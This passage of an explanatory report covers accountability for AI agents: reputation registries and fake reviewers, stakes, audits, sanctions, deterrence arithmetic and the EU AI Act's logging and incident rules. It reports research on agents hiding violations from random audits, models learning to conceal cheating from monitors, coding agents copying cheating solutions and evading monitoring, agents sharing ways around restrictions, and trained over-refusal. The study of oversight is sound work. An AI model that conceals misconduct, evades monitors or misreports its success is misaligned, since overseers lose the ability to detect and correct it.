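Because a reviewer may have used an agent without attaching evidence, Xiong and colleagues checked whether the reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of payment used by x402, a common payment system for agents. Only 6.2% had. The others may have used agents for free, so this doesn't prove that they invented their reviews, but it leaves a stranger with little reason to believe them.

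To estimate what was at stake, the researchers looked at agents on Base whose payments they could trace. The typical agent had received $0.70, which is 259 times the cost of moving its score. This ratio is only a rough guide, because an attacker can't necessarily steal what an agent has earned. But a fake rating costs a fraction of a cent, so almost any gain makes it worthwhile.

Buyers could also infer little from an agent's score on one blockchain about its score on another. Among 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, the correlation between the two scores was 0.05.

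### How the study detected fake reviewers

Sybil identities are multiple accounts that one party runs while pretending they are independent. The reputation registry doesn't let owners rate their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening another account.

Xiong and colleagues looked for such accounts by tracing each reviewer back to the account that first sent it money, then flagging reviewers whose money came from the same original source. In a case they traced separately, one operator had funded 80 accounts on Base. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts then did nothing more.

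A shared source of money suggests common control but doesn't prove it. A cryptocurrency exchange sends money to thousands of unrelated customers, and an app may pay its users' first transaction fees. Xiong and colleagues excluded sources that were programs on the blockchain, but they don't mention excluding exchanges' wallets, so some of the flagged reviewers may be independent. The method can also miss fakes, since a careful attacker could fund each account from a different source. The researchers call the groups candidates and give no error rate. The repetitive behaviour of the largest groups supports their suspicion, but the percentages are best read as estimates. The 59.2% flagged on BNB Smart Chain amounts to only 45 reviewers.

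Some of the flagged feedback was unflattering. For agents with other ratings left, removing the flagged ones lowered scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but raised them by a median of 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain. The study didn't examine whether anyone lost money by relying on a false score.

### Proof of payment and weighted reviewers

Xiong and colleagues recommend that every rating refer to a payment or task that the registry can verify. Reviewers can already attach a proof of payment, but nobody checks it. On Base, 770 records included a proof, and flagged reviewers had written 92.6% of them, the same share as among records with no evidence.

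Checking the payments would make fake ratings more expensive, but an owner could still pay its own agent from a second account and lose only the fee. Requiring payment would also prevent ratings from people who were harmed without buying anything. The client whose tax file went to a stranger never paid for the accounting firm's agent, so he couldn't rate it and would need a separate way to report the incident.

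Another remedy is to give some reviewers more weight than others. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the payments company Circle that does this using only past payments. The system calculates a different score for each buyer. It starts with the providers that the buyer already pays, finds their other customers, and looks at whom else those customers pay.

Suppose a buyer has paid $4 to a translation agent and has never used a research agent. A second customer has paid $8 to each agent, and a third has paid $1 to each. In one version of the system, each of these two customers adds to the research agent's score the smallest payment in the chain that links the buyer to the research agent through that customer. The second customer adds $4 and the third adds $1, which gives the research agent a score of 5.

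Fake customers can raise an agent's score only if they spend real money at a provider the buyer already uses. Ramji and colleagues prove that an attacker who spends *m* dollars at such providers can't raise its agent's score above *m*, however many accounts it opens. The proof assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer already pays. It also assumes that no honest customer has ever paid the attacker's agent, so it doesn't cover a fraudster who first builds a record with honest work.

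Ramji and colleagues tested Anduin on x402 payments, using 813 buyers who went on to try a new provider. The strongest version gave first place to the provider the buyer chose in 22.8% of cases. A standard recommendation method, which counts how many customers of the buyer's existing providers have also paid the new one, did about as well at 23.2% but was far easier to manipulate. An attacker could spend $358 to rank first for all 813 buyers under the standard method, compared with $8,259 under Anduin, equal to 20% of everything those buyers had spent.

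Less ambitious attacks remain cheap. Getting into the top 25 for every buyer would cost $554, and reaching first place for the biggest spender alone would cost $291, or 2.3% of what that buyer had spent. The test also measured how well the system predicts what people buy rather than how good the service is, so an agent that secretly leaks its customers' files could rank very well.

A proposed Ethereum standard would let agents endorse one another directly. If an agent refuses to rely on another, its refusal would override everyone else's endorsements, but only in its own decisions. This would limit the damage from false endorsements if the agent has some reason to be suspicious.

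### Stakes and limits on exposure

An owner can also back its agent with a stake, a deposit that it loses after misconduct. Gatta and colleagues model how large the stake would have to be. Suppose an agent handles $1,000 of its clients' money and could steal 60% of it. Honest work earns a 10% fee, starting again under a new name costs $50, and each dollar of stake costs the owner five cents because the money can't be used elsewhere. If *s* is the stake, cheating stops paying when:

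600 − *s* − 50 ≤ 100 − 0.05*s*

The stake must be at least about $474. This figure leaves out the cost of doing the work, which would raise it, and the value of future business, which would lower it. Even honest owners would give up about $24 of their $100 fee to keep the stake in place.

The model shows that a good reputation can make cheating more tempting for an agent with no stake, even though the agent risks losing future business. With the same figures and no stake, cheating on $100 of clients' money brings in $10, no more than the honest fee. On $10,000, it brings in $5,950, against a fee of $1,000. A better score attracts more money, which gives the agent both more to steal and more to lose, and whether cheating becomes more tempting depends on which grows faster. A score of 98 is therefore a poor reason to hand over ten times as much money as usual. These results are theoretical,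 and Gatta and colleagues don't measure how real agents or their owners behave.

A stake is also useless if nobody can establish that the agent cheated, so it has to come with something like an audit. A participant in the forum discussion *ERC-8004* argued that a stake without a way to verify work and settle disputes gives too little security for most uses.

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) instead limits how much buyers can lose. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust to others, much like a credit limit, and a payment goes through only if chains of trust from buyer to seller can cover the full amount. Suppose two honest agents have each extended $10 of trust to members of a criminal group. Even if the group opens 10,000 accounts that all trust one another without limit, the honest agents can't have more than $20 at risk at any moment.

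The system sets aside the trust behind each payment until the buyer gives feedback. If the feedback is positive, the system releases that trust and adds direct trust in the seller equal to the payment. If the feedback is negative, the system destroys the trust it set aside. If the buyer gives no feedback before a deadline, the system releases the trust without adding more.

In tests with up to 10,000 fake accounts, the possible loss stayed at the original limit. Under two simpler rules, which counted positive ratings or added up their value, the possible loss grew in proportion to the number of accounts. The rule limits the possible loss at any one moment, but not total losses over time. If buyers don't notice a fraud before the deadline, the fraudster gets the trust back and can cheat again. Fraudsters can also earn more trust by doing honest work first.

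A malicious buyer could also use false complaints to destroy trust between honest agents. Zhang and colleagues limit this by capping the length of the chains. If a chain can have at most six links, attackers can destroy at most $5 of trust for every dollar they have paid to honest agents.

AgentValve is a prototype, and it would reject many honest payments in today's thin market. On a network that Zhang and colleagues built from real Ethereum transactions, it accepted 13% of sample payments under its strictest settings and 50% under its loosest. Approving a common payment costs about $0.04 to $0.21 at Ethereum's prices, while the median payment in Ramji and colleagues' data was one cent. The system therefore makes more sense for buying a $300 flight than for buying a single web search.

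### Scores from an auditor

The validation registry would allow an auditor to issue the score. Under the later Ethereum draft, validators answer a request with a number from 0 to 100. This score should be better evidence than a stranger's rating, because the validator can rerun the work or examine how the agent produced it.

However, in that draft only the agent's owner or operator can request a check, and they choose the validator. The polluting plants in Gujarat also chose their own auditors, and the audits were nearly useless. One advantage of the registry over a private audit is that requests are public, so a reader could see that an owner had asked five validators and received only two answers. Both drafts leave paying validators and punishing dishonest ones to the separate checking services.

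Most small jobs are too expensive to check individually. Ramji and colleagues note that paid evaluators can charge a minimum of around $1, a hundred times the typical payment. An auditor could instead check a random sample of an agent's jobs. Checking one in a thousand at $1 each would add a tenth of a cent per job. The auditor could then estimate how often the agent fails, but would not catch every failure.

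### Cases that a score handles badly

Owners can sell an ERC-8004 identity, and the ratings go with it. A criminal could buy one with years of good feedback and use it to steal from the first customers who trust the score. Banning transfers would disrupt honest platforms that register agents for customers. An account linked to one platform, Nookplot, had passed on 6,909 of its 6,975 identities. A better rule would be to show the date of each transfer and calculate a separate score for the period since. This would still miss sales in which the seller hands over the account's private key, because the ledger would show no change of owner.

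A change of model causes a similar problem, since an owner can update an agent's registration file and keep its ratings. Suppose an agent has 100 ratings of 95, and a new model makes it so much worse that every later customer gives it 40. The plain average falls below 70 only after 84 bad ratings. Gatta and colleagues' model gives recent ratings more weight, for example:

new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × latest rating

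With this formula, the score falls below 70 after six bad ratings. But the formula makes manipulation easier, because one fake rating of 100 would raise a score of 40 by six points, compared with 0.6 under the average of 100 ratings. Storing the model and tool versions with each rating would avoid this trade-off, because the agent could then have a separate score for each version, with the older scores as background.

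Newcomers have no history to score. If a market gives them a neutral 50, an agent with a score of 20 gains by registering again under a new name. If it starts them at 0, honest newcomers may never find a first customer. Anduin leaves new agents unrated until a customer with a connection to the buyer has paid them. AgentValve lets a new seller buy its first trust, dollar for dollar, with a non-refundable fee. This makes repeated fresh starts unprofitable, but honest sellers have to pay as well. An admission audit is particularly useful for newcomers because it doesn't depend on past customers. A newcomer that passed one could start with small jobs and build a record.

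The reputation registry also has no good way to correct a false rating. Only the reviewer can withdraw it. Anyone can attach a reply, such as evidence of a refund, but the reply doesn't change the average, and nobody has the authority to decide who is right.

### Fairness when people are scored

ERC-8004 rates agents, but many agents have a single developer, whose income depends on the score. Users can be scored too. If mail services scored their users, an employee whose agent followed a hidden instruction and forwarded a client list would lose standing for something she didn't do. Other services could then receive her low score without any information about the incident.

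One protection is to limit the effect of each negative rating. In AgentValve, a seller's negative feedback about a buyer reduces only the trust that the seller itself had extended to that buyer. A seller therefore can't punish a customer for complaining by directly turning every other seller against her. However, a dishonest customer can move on to the next seller, so a shared warning may be justified when the harm is serious and someone has examined the evidence.

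Methods that work fairly well for accounts can be unfair to people. A filter based on shared funding could treat one company's employees or members of a family as a single fake reviewer. Weighting by money gives wealthy customers more influence. In Ramji and colleagues' test group, the 79 biggest spenders accounted for 91% of all spending, so a dollar-weighted score would mostly reflect their choices.

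A blockchain is also a bad place to keep a person's record. The reputation registry marks withdrawn feedback as withdrawn but never deletes it. This helps auditors trace what happened, but it harms people who were falsely accused. A service that scores people could keep the underlying records off the blockchain, under controlled access, and stop counting old incidents after a fixed period.

An automated flag is unverified, so it shouldn't lower a person's score until somebody has investigated it. When a score falls, the person needs to know which record caused the drop and to have someone other than the scorer review the decision. About one in nine appeals against Anthropic's account bans succeeded, even though the company was reviewing its own decisions. During an appeal, a service could suspend only risky actions, such as large payments, and leave the rest of the account open. If the appeal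 succeeds, the scorer has to notify every service that received the old score.

Services that score users have a fair reason to keep their detection rules secret, since explanations could help cheats avoid detection. But they can still show the employee the email that counted against her, so that she can point out that a hidden instruction caused it.

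## Sanctions and when they deter

An agent with a low credibility score loses some customers, which is a mild sanction. After an adverse finding, stores, providers, regulators and courts can impose heavier ones.

| Sanction | Who can impose it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of an action | The operator, or the service that receives the request | The agent tries another route |
| Removal from a store | The store | The developer republishes under a new name |
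| Suspension of an account or credential | The provider or server that issued it | The user opens another account |
| Forfeited deposit | Whoever holds the deposit | The gain was larger than the deposit |
| Penalty under a contract | The other party to the contract | The offender has no money, or a court won't enforce it |
| Fine | A regulator or court | Nobody can identify the offender, or it is abroad |
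| Civil liability | A court, if the injured party sues | The injured party can't prove who was at fault |

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out two limits on how large a contractual penalty can be. It can't exceed the capital the other party could pay from, and since a 2015 decision English courts won't enforce a penalty that is out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest. The accounting firm therefore couldn't protect itself by charging the developer of its email skill £1 billion for each misdirected message.

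Refusing an action prevents the harm instead of punishing it. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, compared the two approaches in a simulated town where agents running on xAI's Grok model could steal, punch, intimidate and set fire to buildings. When the system refused crimes before they took effect, it refused 341 attempts over 18 runs, and no crime succeeded. Two of the three researchers had designed the refusal protocol, and the agents had no way to attack it. Refusal also works only if a program can recognise the harm, and it probably couldn't have done so with the misdirected tax file.

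### Why the sanction must reach a person or firm

In other runs, the agents could report crimes, and the system punished offenders afterwards. This had no visible effect on the agents it punished. In one study, after half of the sanctions, the same agent committed another crime within about an hour of game time. A single agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and committed at least 86% of the crimes. Its prompt had encouraged it to offend, so we can't tell from this study how often ordinary agents would do the same. Punishment may have affected the other agents. In four of five matched pairs of runs, they committed fewer crimes when a shared record could prove the reports than when only witnesses could, but five pairs is a small sample.

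Rejection may not change an agent's behaviour either. EconoTimes' *Harvard Job-Market Paper Finds AI Agents Copy Accepted Cheating Solutions at 94%* describes experiments by Sumer Vaid on 20,111 agents from six leading models. Vaid found that 94% of the coding agents that saw an accepted cheating solution copied one, and that the cheating persisted after rejection.

Suspending an agent's credential is worthwhile because it stops further harm, but it deters misconduct only to the extent that the developer, operator or user loses something as a result. The agent itself has no money and may keep no memory of the sanction, and its owner can restart it as a fresh copy at any time.

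A company that trains its own model can also sanction the model through the training objective. In reinforcement learning, the model tries a task in many ways, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more common. If the company lowers the score for misconduct, later versions of the model should misbehave less. A store or an accounting firm can't do this with someone else's model. The company training the model needs a reason to do it, which a fine or lost business may provide.

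### The basic condition

In October 2026, Gans and Holden (2026) published *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, a theoretical paper that starts from the economist Gary Becker's account of crime and punishment. Someone who weighs costs against benefits won't break a rule if the expected sanction exceeds the gain:

probability of detection × sanction > gain

If the gain is 100 and the probability of detection is 2%, the sanction must be above 5,000, because 0.02 × 5,000 = 100. At a detection rate of 20%, anything above 500 is enough.

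Whether a sanction deters cheating also depends on the cost of behaving honestly. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) gives an example in which an applicant can earn a good result honestly at a cost of 0.6, or fake a report of their assets at a cost of 0.2 and risk a penalty of 2 if caught. With a 5% chance of detection, faking has an expected cost of 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant cheats. With a 40% chance, the expected cost is 1.0, so the applicant does better by being honest. The two options cost the same at 20%. If honesty cost only 0.3, a detection rate just above 5% would be enough to deter cheating. A store could therefore reduce cheating without more policing by making it quicker and cheaper to pass review honestly.

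False findings weaken deterrence because they lead to sanctions for honest behaviour too. If the accounting firm faces a 2% chance of a sanction when it breaks a rule and a 1% chance when it doesn't, breaking the rule raises the chance by only one percentage point. The sanction must then exceed 10,000 to outweigh a gain of 100. If both chances were 2%, no sanction of any size would deter anyone.

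### Offenders who start again

All of this assumes that the offender stays to pay the sanction. Someone who can abandon an identity and open another will pay only if the sanction is lower than the value of the old identity. That value includes its future business, ratings and deposit, plus the cost of replacing it. The condition becomes:

probability of detection × the smaller of the sanction and the identity's value > gain

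Suppose the official sanction is 5,000, but an offender can escape it by abandoning an identity worth 300. At 2% detection, the expected loss is then 6 rather than 100. Detection would have to exceed 33% to deter a gain of 100. If the identity were worth less than 100, even certain detection wouldn't be enough.

Accounts on ClawHub were easy to open at the start of 2026, so an attacker who had prepared several would lose almost nothing when the store banned one. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts allegedly belonging to Alibaba, the traffic only moved to another. Anthropic's ban total counts accounts, not people, so someone banned 50 times under different accounts would be counted 50 times. Most of the malicious skills that Yang and colleagues collected from ClawHub were copies of others. This shows how easily a removed skill could return, though it doesn't measure repeat offending,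 because not every copy follows a ban.

A store can make an identity more valuable by requiring a deposit or giving new accounts few permissions. It can also verify who owns an account, so that a ban applies to the person and not just the account. An established business is easier to deter. An accounting firm can't easily abandon its clients and name, and a factory is even harder to replace. In Gujarat, pollution fell mostly at the plants that faced the harshest penalties. Sanctions therefore work best on firms with a reputation to lose and worst on the anonymous publishers who plant malicious skills.

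### When rare random audits are enough

Gans and Holden examine a company that trains an agent and audits a random selection of its runs. In their model, the agent can do a task in an authorised or an unauthorised way, and it can put effort into hiding a violation. The company commits in advance to the odds of an audit and sets the sanction in the training objective. Rare audits can make following the rules the best choice for every type of agent if three conditions hold:

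- Some evidence of the violation survives the agent's attempts to hide it.
- The agent can't find out before acting whether an audit will follow.
- The company can make the sanction as large as necessary, and isn't limited to withholding the task's reward.

A company can set penalties more freely than a court can, because a court can't collect a fine larger than a person's wealth, while the penalty in a training objective is a number with no such limit.

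An invented example shows how hiding affects the amount of auditing required. A violation gains 100, the sanction is 1,000, and the agent can hide the violation partly or thoroughly. For each choice, the company has to audit at least this share of runs:

(gain − cost of hiding) ÷ (chance that an audit finds the violation × sanction)

| How well the agent hides the violation | Cost of hiding | Chance that an audit finds it | Share of runs to audit |
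|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 100% | 10% |
| Partly | 20 | 50% | 16% |
| Thoroughly | 60 | 10% | 40% |

The company has to deter the most profitable option, so it must audit 40% of runs, four times as many as it would if agents couldn't hide anything. With a sanction of 20,000, it would need to audit only 2%.

More auditing deters some violations but gives the agent more reason to hide the rest. With the sanction at 1,000 and audits of 2% of runs, the agent in the example does best by not hiding, and the company catches 2% of the agent's violations. At 8%, the agent does best by hiding partially, and the company catches 4%. At 15%, it does best by hiding thoroughly, and the company catches only 1.5%, a smaller share than when it audited 2% of runs. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*, warns that a falling detection rate doesn't necessarily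 mean the problem has gone away. Gans and Holden add that each remaining violation can do more harm to outsiders.

The second condition matters most when audits are rare. Suppose the agent gains 100 by breaking the rule on an unaudited run, and loses 30 by finding out beforehand whether the company will audit. If the company audits 2% of runs and the agent breaks the rule only on the others, it gains 0.98 × 100 − 30 = 68 per run on average. The size of the sanction makes no difference because the agent never incurs it. The company would have to audit at least 70% of runs to make this strategy unprofitable. It would do better to choose which runs to audit after the agent has finished them.

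If the agent can erase all the evidence for less than it gains from the violation, no amount of auditing or sanctions will deter every type of agent. In the example, erasing everything at a cost of 60 would guarantee the agent a profit of 40. The company then has to raise the cost of hiding evidence, remove some of the ways to hide it, or reduce the gain from the violation. A second writer outside the agent's control can help with the first two.

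Giving an agent credit for stopping reduces its incentive to cheat. Suppose a task has no authorised solution, completing it earns a reward of 100, and an agent caught cheating only loses that reward. Even if the company catches 90% of cheating, an attempt with no other downside earns 10 on average, while stopping earns nothing. Any credit above 10 for stopping would make it the better choice.

Gans and Holden think this helps explain the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the tasks the agents discussed had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and the agents expected disqualification at worst. Those that believed they were already disqualified had nothing more to lose. The evidence of the main violation survived the attempts to alter it, so Gans and Holden blame the small sanction and OpenAI's decision to settle on the grader in advance, which gave the agents a reason to learn how it worked.

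The results depend on the agent understanding the audit rules, judging the odds correctly and behaving in line with its training objective. Gans and Holden warn that a sanction on paper need not change which action an agent prefers. The agent may lose nothing by hiding if it uses the company's own resources to do so. As Nordqvist notes, Gans and Holden didn't test any of this in a working company.

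### What penalties do in training

In theory, auditing 2% of runs with a fine of 50 should deter as well as auditing 20% with a fine of 5, because the expected fine is 1 in both cases. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this on a small Qwen model in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. An automatic scorer graded the model's answers during training, and the model learned to raise its scores by more than its answers improved. Each audit replaced the grade with one from a more reliable scorer and fined the model if the first grade had been much too high.

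AI judges then compared the model's answers from before and after this training. They preferred the later answers 66.6% of the time when training included no audits, 67.2% with rare, severe audits and 71.4% with frequent, mild ones. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to a few enormous fines dominating the training updates. The model had fewer than two billion parameters and wasn't trying to alter any records, so larger agents may respond differently. Still, the result is a good reason not to rely on a huge penalty that the model rarely encounters.

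Penalties can also teach a model to hide its misconduct. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, compares training to natural selection. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of open cheating but only 15% of hidden cheating, and the company withholds the reward whenever the monitor catches the model. Hiding then preserves an extra 75% of the full reward on average, so training favours it over open cheating unless hiding itself reduces the reward by at least that much. Hochberg cites an experiment in which a model lost reward whenever a second model caught it cheating. With prolonged training, it kept cheating but stopped revealing its intent.

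The company could add a fine, but that helps only if the monitor flags hidden cheating more often than honest work. Suppose hidden cheating earns 0.75 of the reward on average after its costs, and the monitor also flags 5% of honest work. On a task that the model can't solve honestly, the fine has to satisfy:

(0.15 − 0.05) × fine > 0.75

To deter cheating, the penalty must be more than 7.5 times the reward. The company can't work this out from the monitor's flags alone, because they don't show how much cheating the monitor missed.

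Hochberg's model supports two other remedies. The company can repair the flaw that makes cheating possible, although it will mostly repair flaws that its monitors reveal. It can also reward the AI model for reporting that a task can't be solved, and check some of the reports. Suppose a report earns 0.8 of the full reward unless a check shows it is wrong, the company checks half of all reports, and the AI model is 90% sure that the task is unsolvable. A report then earns 0.8 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.76 on average, slightly more than hidden cheating.

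According to Hochberg, OpenAI doesn't change the training rewards of runs that its misalignment monitors flag, because doing so might teach models to hide misalignment. It is also expanding its task graders to reward models for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

### When alarms outnumber reviewers

Developers can adapt to sanctions too. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a firm that can redesign a harmful practice after a regulator detects and punishes it. The regulator then has to detect the new version. When sanctions are limited, the firm may comply from the start, do harm until the regulator recognises it, or keep redesigning indefinitely. An example of the last would be a skill developer who changes a few lines after every removal.

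In Jin and colleagues' theoretical model of firms and regulators, AI monitoring can end the cycle in which a firm responds to each enforcement case with a redesign, but only if the regulator's investment crosses a threshold. Below that threshold, monitoring may detect more violations without reducing total harm, because each case leads to a new version and another case. The threshold rises if the firm also uses AI to make redesign cheaper. Jin and colleagues don't estimate where the threshold lies for agents.

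They find that congestion is worst when people must review what the AI flags and there are too few reviewers. False alarms then matter as much as missed violations. Suppose a provider monitors 10,000 agent sessions a day and 2% of them, or 200, contain a violation. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, and misrepresenting their success in a similar share. Suppose also that the provider's reviewers can examine 200 flagged sessions a day, which they choose at random.

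| Monitor | Sessions flagged | Violations that reviewers confirm | Sanction needed to deter a gain of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 670 | 54 | About 370 |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 5% | 690 | 58 | About 345 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 278 | 129 | About 155 |

Cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% adds 75 confirmed violations a day, while perfect detection adds only four. The provider could also hire more reviewers or have them review the most serious flags first. This many false alarms is realistic. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches in a study of AI auditors, so three in five reviews would be wasted.

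### Mistaken and excessive sanctions

A provider could clear the backlog by letting the monitor suspend accounts without review. In the first row of the table, this would suspend 490 innocent users a day to stop 180 violations. A wrongly suspended business may lose access to its email or records. The bans that Anthropic reversed on appeal show that such mistakes are common.

The party imposing the sanctions may also be dishonest. In another of Hyland-Wood and colleagues' studies, agents belonged to three organisations, one of which ran the system that judged complaints. When that organisation cheated, the system let through 71 crimes by the organisation's own agents and upheld none of 42 complaints against them. It also upheld all 55 false reports the organisation made against innocent agents. With a record that every organisation could check, the same cheating produced no crimes and no false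 convictions in ten runs. A store that sells its own agents has a similar conflict of interest when it decides whether to remove a competitor's.

A sanction that is reasonable at a low detection rate can be excessive at a high one. TechRadar's *AI and the Future of Law Enforcement* warns that many laws are so broad that ordinary life would become legally hazardous if AI raised the chance of enforcement from 1% to 99%. A fine of 5,000 balances a gain of 100 at 2% detection, but at 99% detection the expected fine is 4,950. Regulators and stores that improve their monitoring should therefore reduce their penalties.

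Excessive penalties cause developers to remove useful functions and operators to demand approval for trivial actions. Models can become over-cautious too. When Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen model against a scorer that favoured deflection, the share of ordinary factual questions it left unanswered rose from 10% to 67%. The scorer's preference caused this rise, but a sanction that heavily penalised wrong answers and ignored useless ones would create much the same incentive.

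### Graded sanctions and safe harbours

Graded sanctions match the response to the strength of the evidence and the seriousness of the violation. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends more scrutiny after a doubtful flag, restrictions such as limits on communication after an audit gives moderate confidence, and sanctions once confidence is high. At the accounting firm, a single alarm could lead to a closer look at the agent's emails. If the logs did not match, the agent might need approval for every attachment, and if a violation were confirmed, it would lose its credential. The early steps can begin within seconds and are easy to undo, so a mistake does less damage.

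Grading penalties also gives an offender a reason to stop. If the first small violation already brings the maximum penalty, a second or larger one adds no penalty, as with the agents that believed they were already disqualified. Destroying evidence needs its own heavy penalty. If a firm would be fined 1,000 for losing a log and 5,000 for the violation recorded in it, the firm would save 4,000 by losing the log.

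Penalties can also discourage companies from reporting incidents. Companies already have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and a fine for every reported incident would add another. Import AI (2026) recounts how agents that OpenAI was running in June used an obscure German wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. After outside researchers described the incident, OpenAI acknowledged it and said it is working on a framework for when and how to share such cases. Individuals who report others also need protection. In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulation, offenders later targeted the agents that had reported them.

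A safe harbour is a rule that spares a party some sanction if it meets stated conditions, such as reporting an incident promptly and preserving the logs. The discount has to be large when detection is unlikely. Suppose a firm gains 100 from a violation and, if it stays silent, faces a 2% chance of a 6,000 fine, an expected cost of 120. A guaranteed fine of 110 for firms that report would encourage reporting and still outweigh the gain. But if the maximum fine is 4,000, the expected cost of silence is only 80. No fine after a report can then be both below 80, to encourage reporting, and above 100, to deter the violation. Gans and Holden likewise find that leniency after an agent's breach fails when disclosure and deterrence require incompatible fines. They suggest adding a sanction for continuing after the breach, which can work if continuing without leaving evidence is burdensome enough for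 the agent and no cap keeps the sanction too low.

Leniency is easier to justify for accidents. The accounting firm gained nothing by sending the tax file to a stranger, so waiving a fine in return for a prompt report would weaken deterrence only slightly. It would still be reasonable to penalise the firm for switching off the approval step, because that saved it time by putting its clients at risk.

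The EU offers vaguer leniency. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that the European Commission will focus on whether companies that signed its voluntary code of practice are following it, and has told them to expect "increased trust". This may encourage companies to sign, but a company deciding whether to report an embarrassing incident would want to know which penalties the Commission would waive.

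A well-designed safe harbour would exclude deliberate violations, repeated failures and the destruction of records. It would also leave the client's claim for compensation intact, because the stranger still has his tax file even if the firm reports the failure promptly.

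## Who is legally answerable, and where responsibility is lost

A fine or a safe harbour works only if somebody is legally responsible and a regulator or court can reach them. An accountability gap exists when an agent causes harm or breaks a rule, and either nobody can establish what happened or nobody can make a responsible person or organisation answer for it. The table shows five forms of this gap, using the accounting firm's misdirected tax file as an example.

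| Form of gap | Example | What could close it |
|---|---|---|
| No record | The log omits the recipient | A duty to keep adequate logs |
| No identifiable party | An anonymous account published the email skill | Verified identities |
| Several parties, each with partial control | The model confused two names, the skill didn't check the address, and the firm had switched off the approval step | A rule for dividing liability |
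| A responsible party nobody can reach | The skill's publisher lives abroad and has no assets | A representative, store or insurer that answers instead |
| A finding nobody must act on | An auditor had warned about the approval step, and the firm ignored the warning | A regulator or contract that can enforce the finding |

Fixing one of these five weak points may achieve little if the others remain. Suppose a case gets past each point 80% of the time, independently of the others. Somebody then answers for the harm in 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of cases. A law that guaranteed perfect logs would raise this to only about 41%.

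The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face is an example of the last form. According to *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026), OpenAI's security staff found the agents' message board weeks before the attack and advised that the test didn't need to stop. The people who led a later security response didn't know about the board. They fixed a vulnerability and tightened access, the tests resumed, and the agents set up another board. OpenAI had the records and was clearly the responsible company, but nobody was required to put the warnings together before the tests restarted. Singh wants OpenAI's safety team to review such findings before tests restart, with the power to withhold approval.

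### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains detailed rules on logging and oversight, but they apply only to "high-risk" systems and have not yet taken effect. An agent isn't high-risk merely because it acts with little supervision. It falls into this category in two situations:

- Under Annex I, the agent is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs outside assessment under EU product law. Some medical devices are an example.
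- Under Annex III, its provider intends it for a listed use, such as ranking job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. The Act exempts systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task, but never those that profile people.

An agent that ranks job applicants would therefore normally be high-risk, while the accounting firm's email agent would not. The high-risk logging rules wouldn't cover the tax file even if they were already in effect.

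In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The Annex III rules would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, lists both the Act and the amendment as "in force", but a law can be in force before all its duties apply.

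The table summarises the main duties in the amended Act, which the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer operates it.

| Duty | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Build the system to record events automatically, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
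| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand its limits and stop it | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority |
| Monitoring after release | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life | Follow the instructions, watch for risks and suspend use if a serious one appears |
| Serious incidents | Report to the authorities within 15 days at most, or sooner in the gravest cases, and investigate | Inform the provider immediately, then the authorities |

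Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to property, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Before telling the authorities about an incident, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could hinder a later inquiry into the causes. The amendment didn't postpone the part of the Act that contains the monitoring and incident duties, but these duties cover only high-risk systems, so in practice they won't apply until the postponed dates for those systems.

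These rules should reduce the number of missing records, but they don't guarantee useful ones. Zhao points out that the Act's logging article doesn't say which records would settle a given claim. Six months may also be too short if an applicant learns only later that an agent rejected her unfairly.

Annex III agents released before 2 December 2027 are also exempt unless their design changes significantly after that date, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Most agents change often, but a developer could argue that replacing an agent's underlying model does not change its design.

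The maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. The maximum is therefore €60 million for a company with a turnover of €2 billion, and €30,000 for a firm with a turnover of €1 million.

The amendment extends these fines to duties within the supply chain. The provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access the suppliers will give. If another company modifies a system enough to become its new provider, the original provider must cooperate with that company. Fines for refusing should help where several companies each control part of an agent and none can explain a failure alone.

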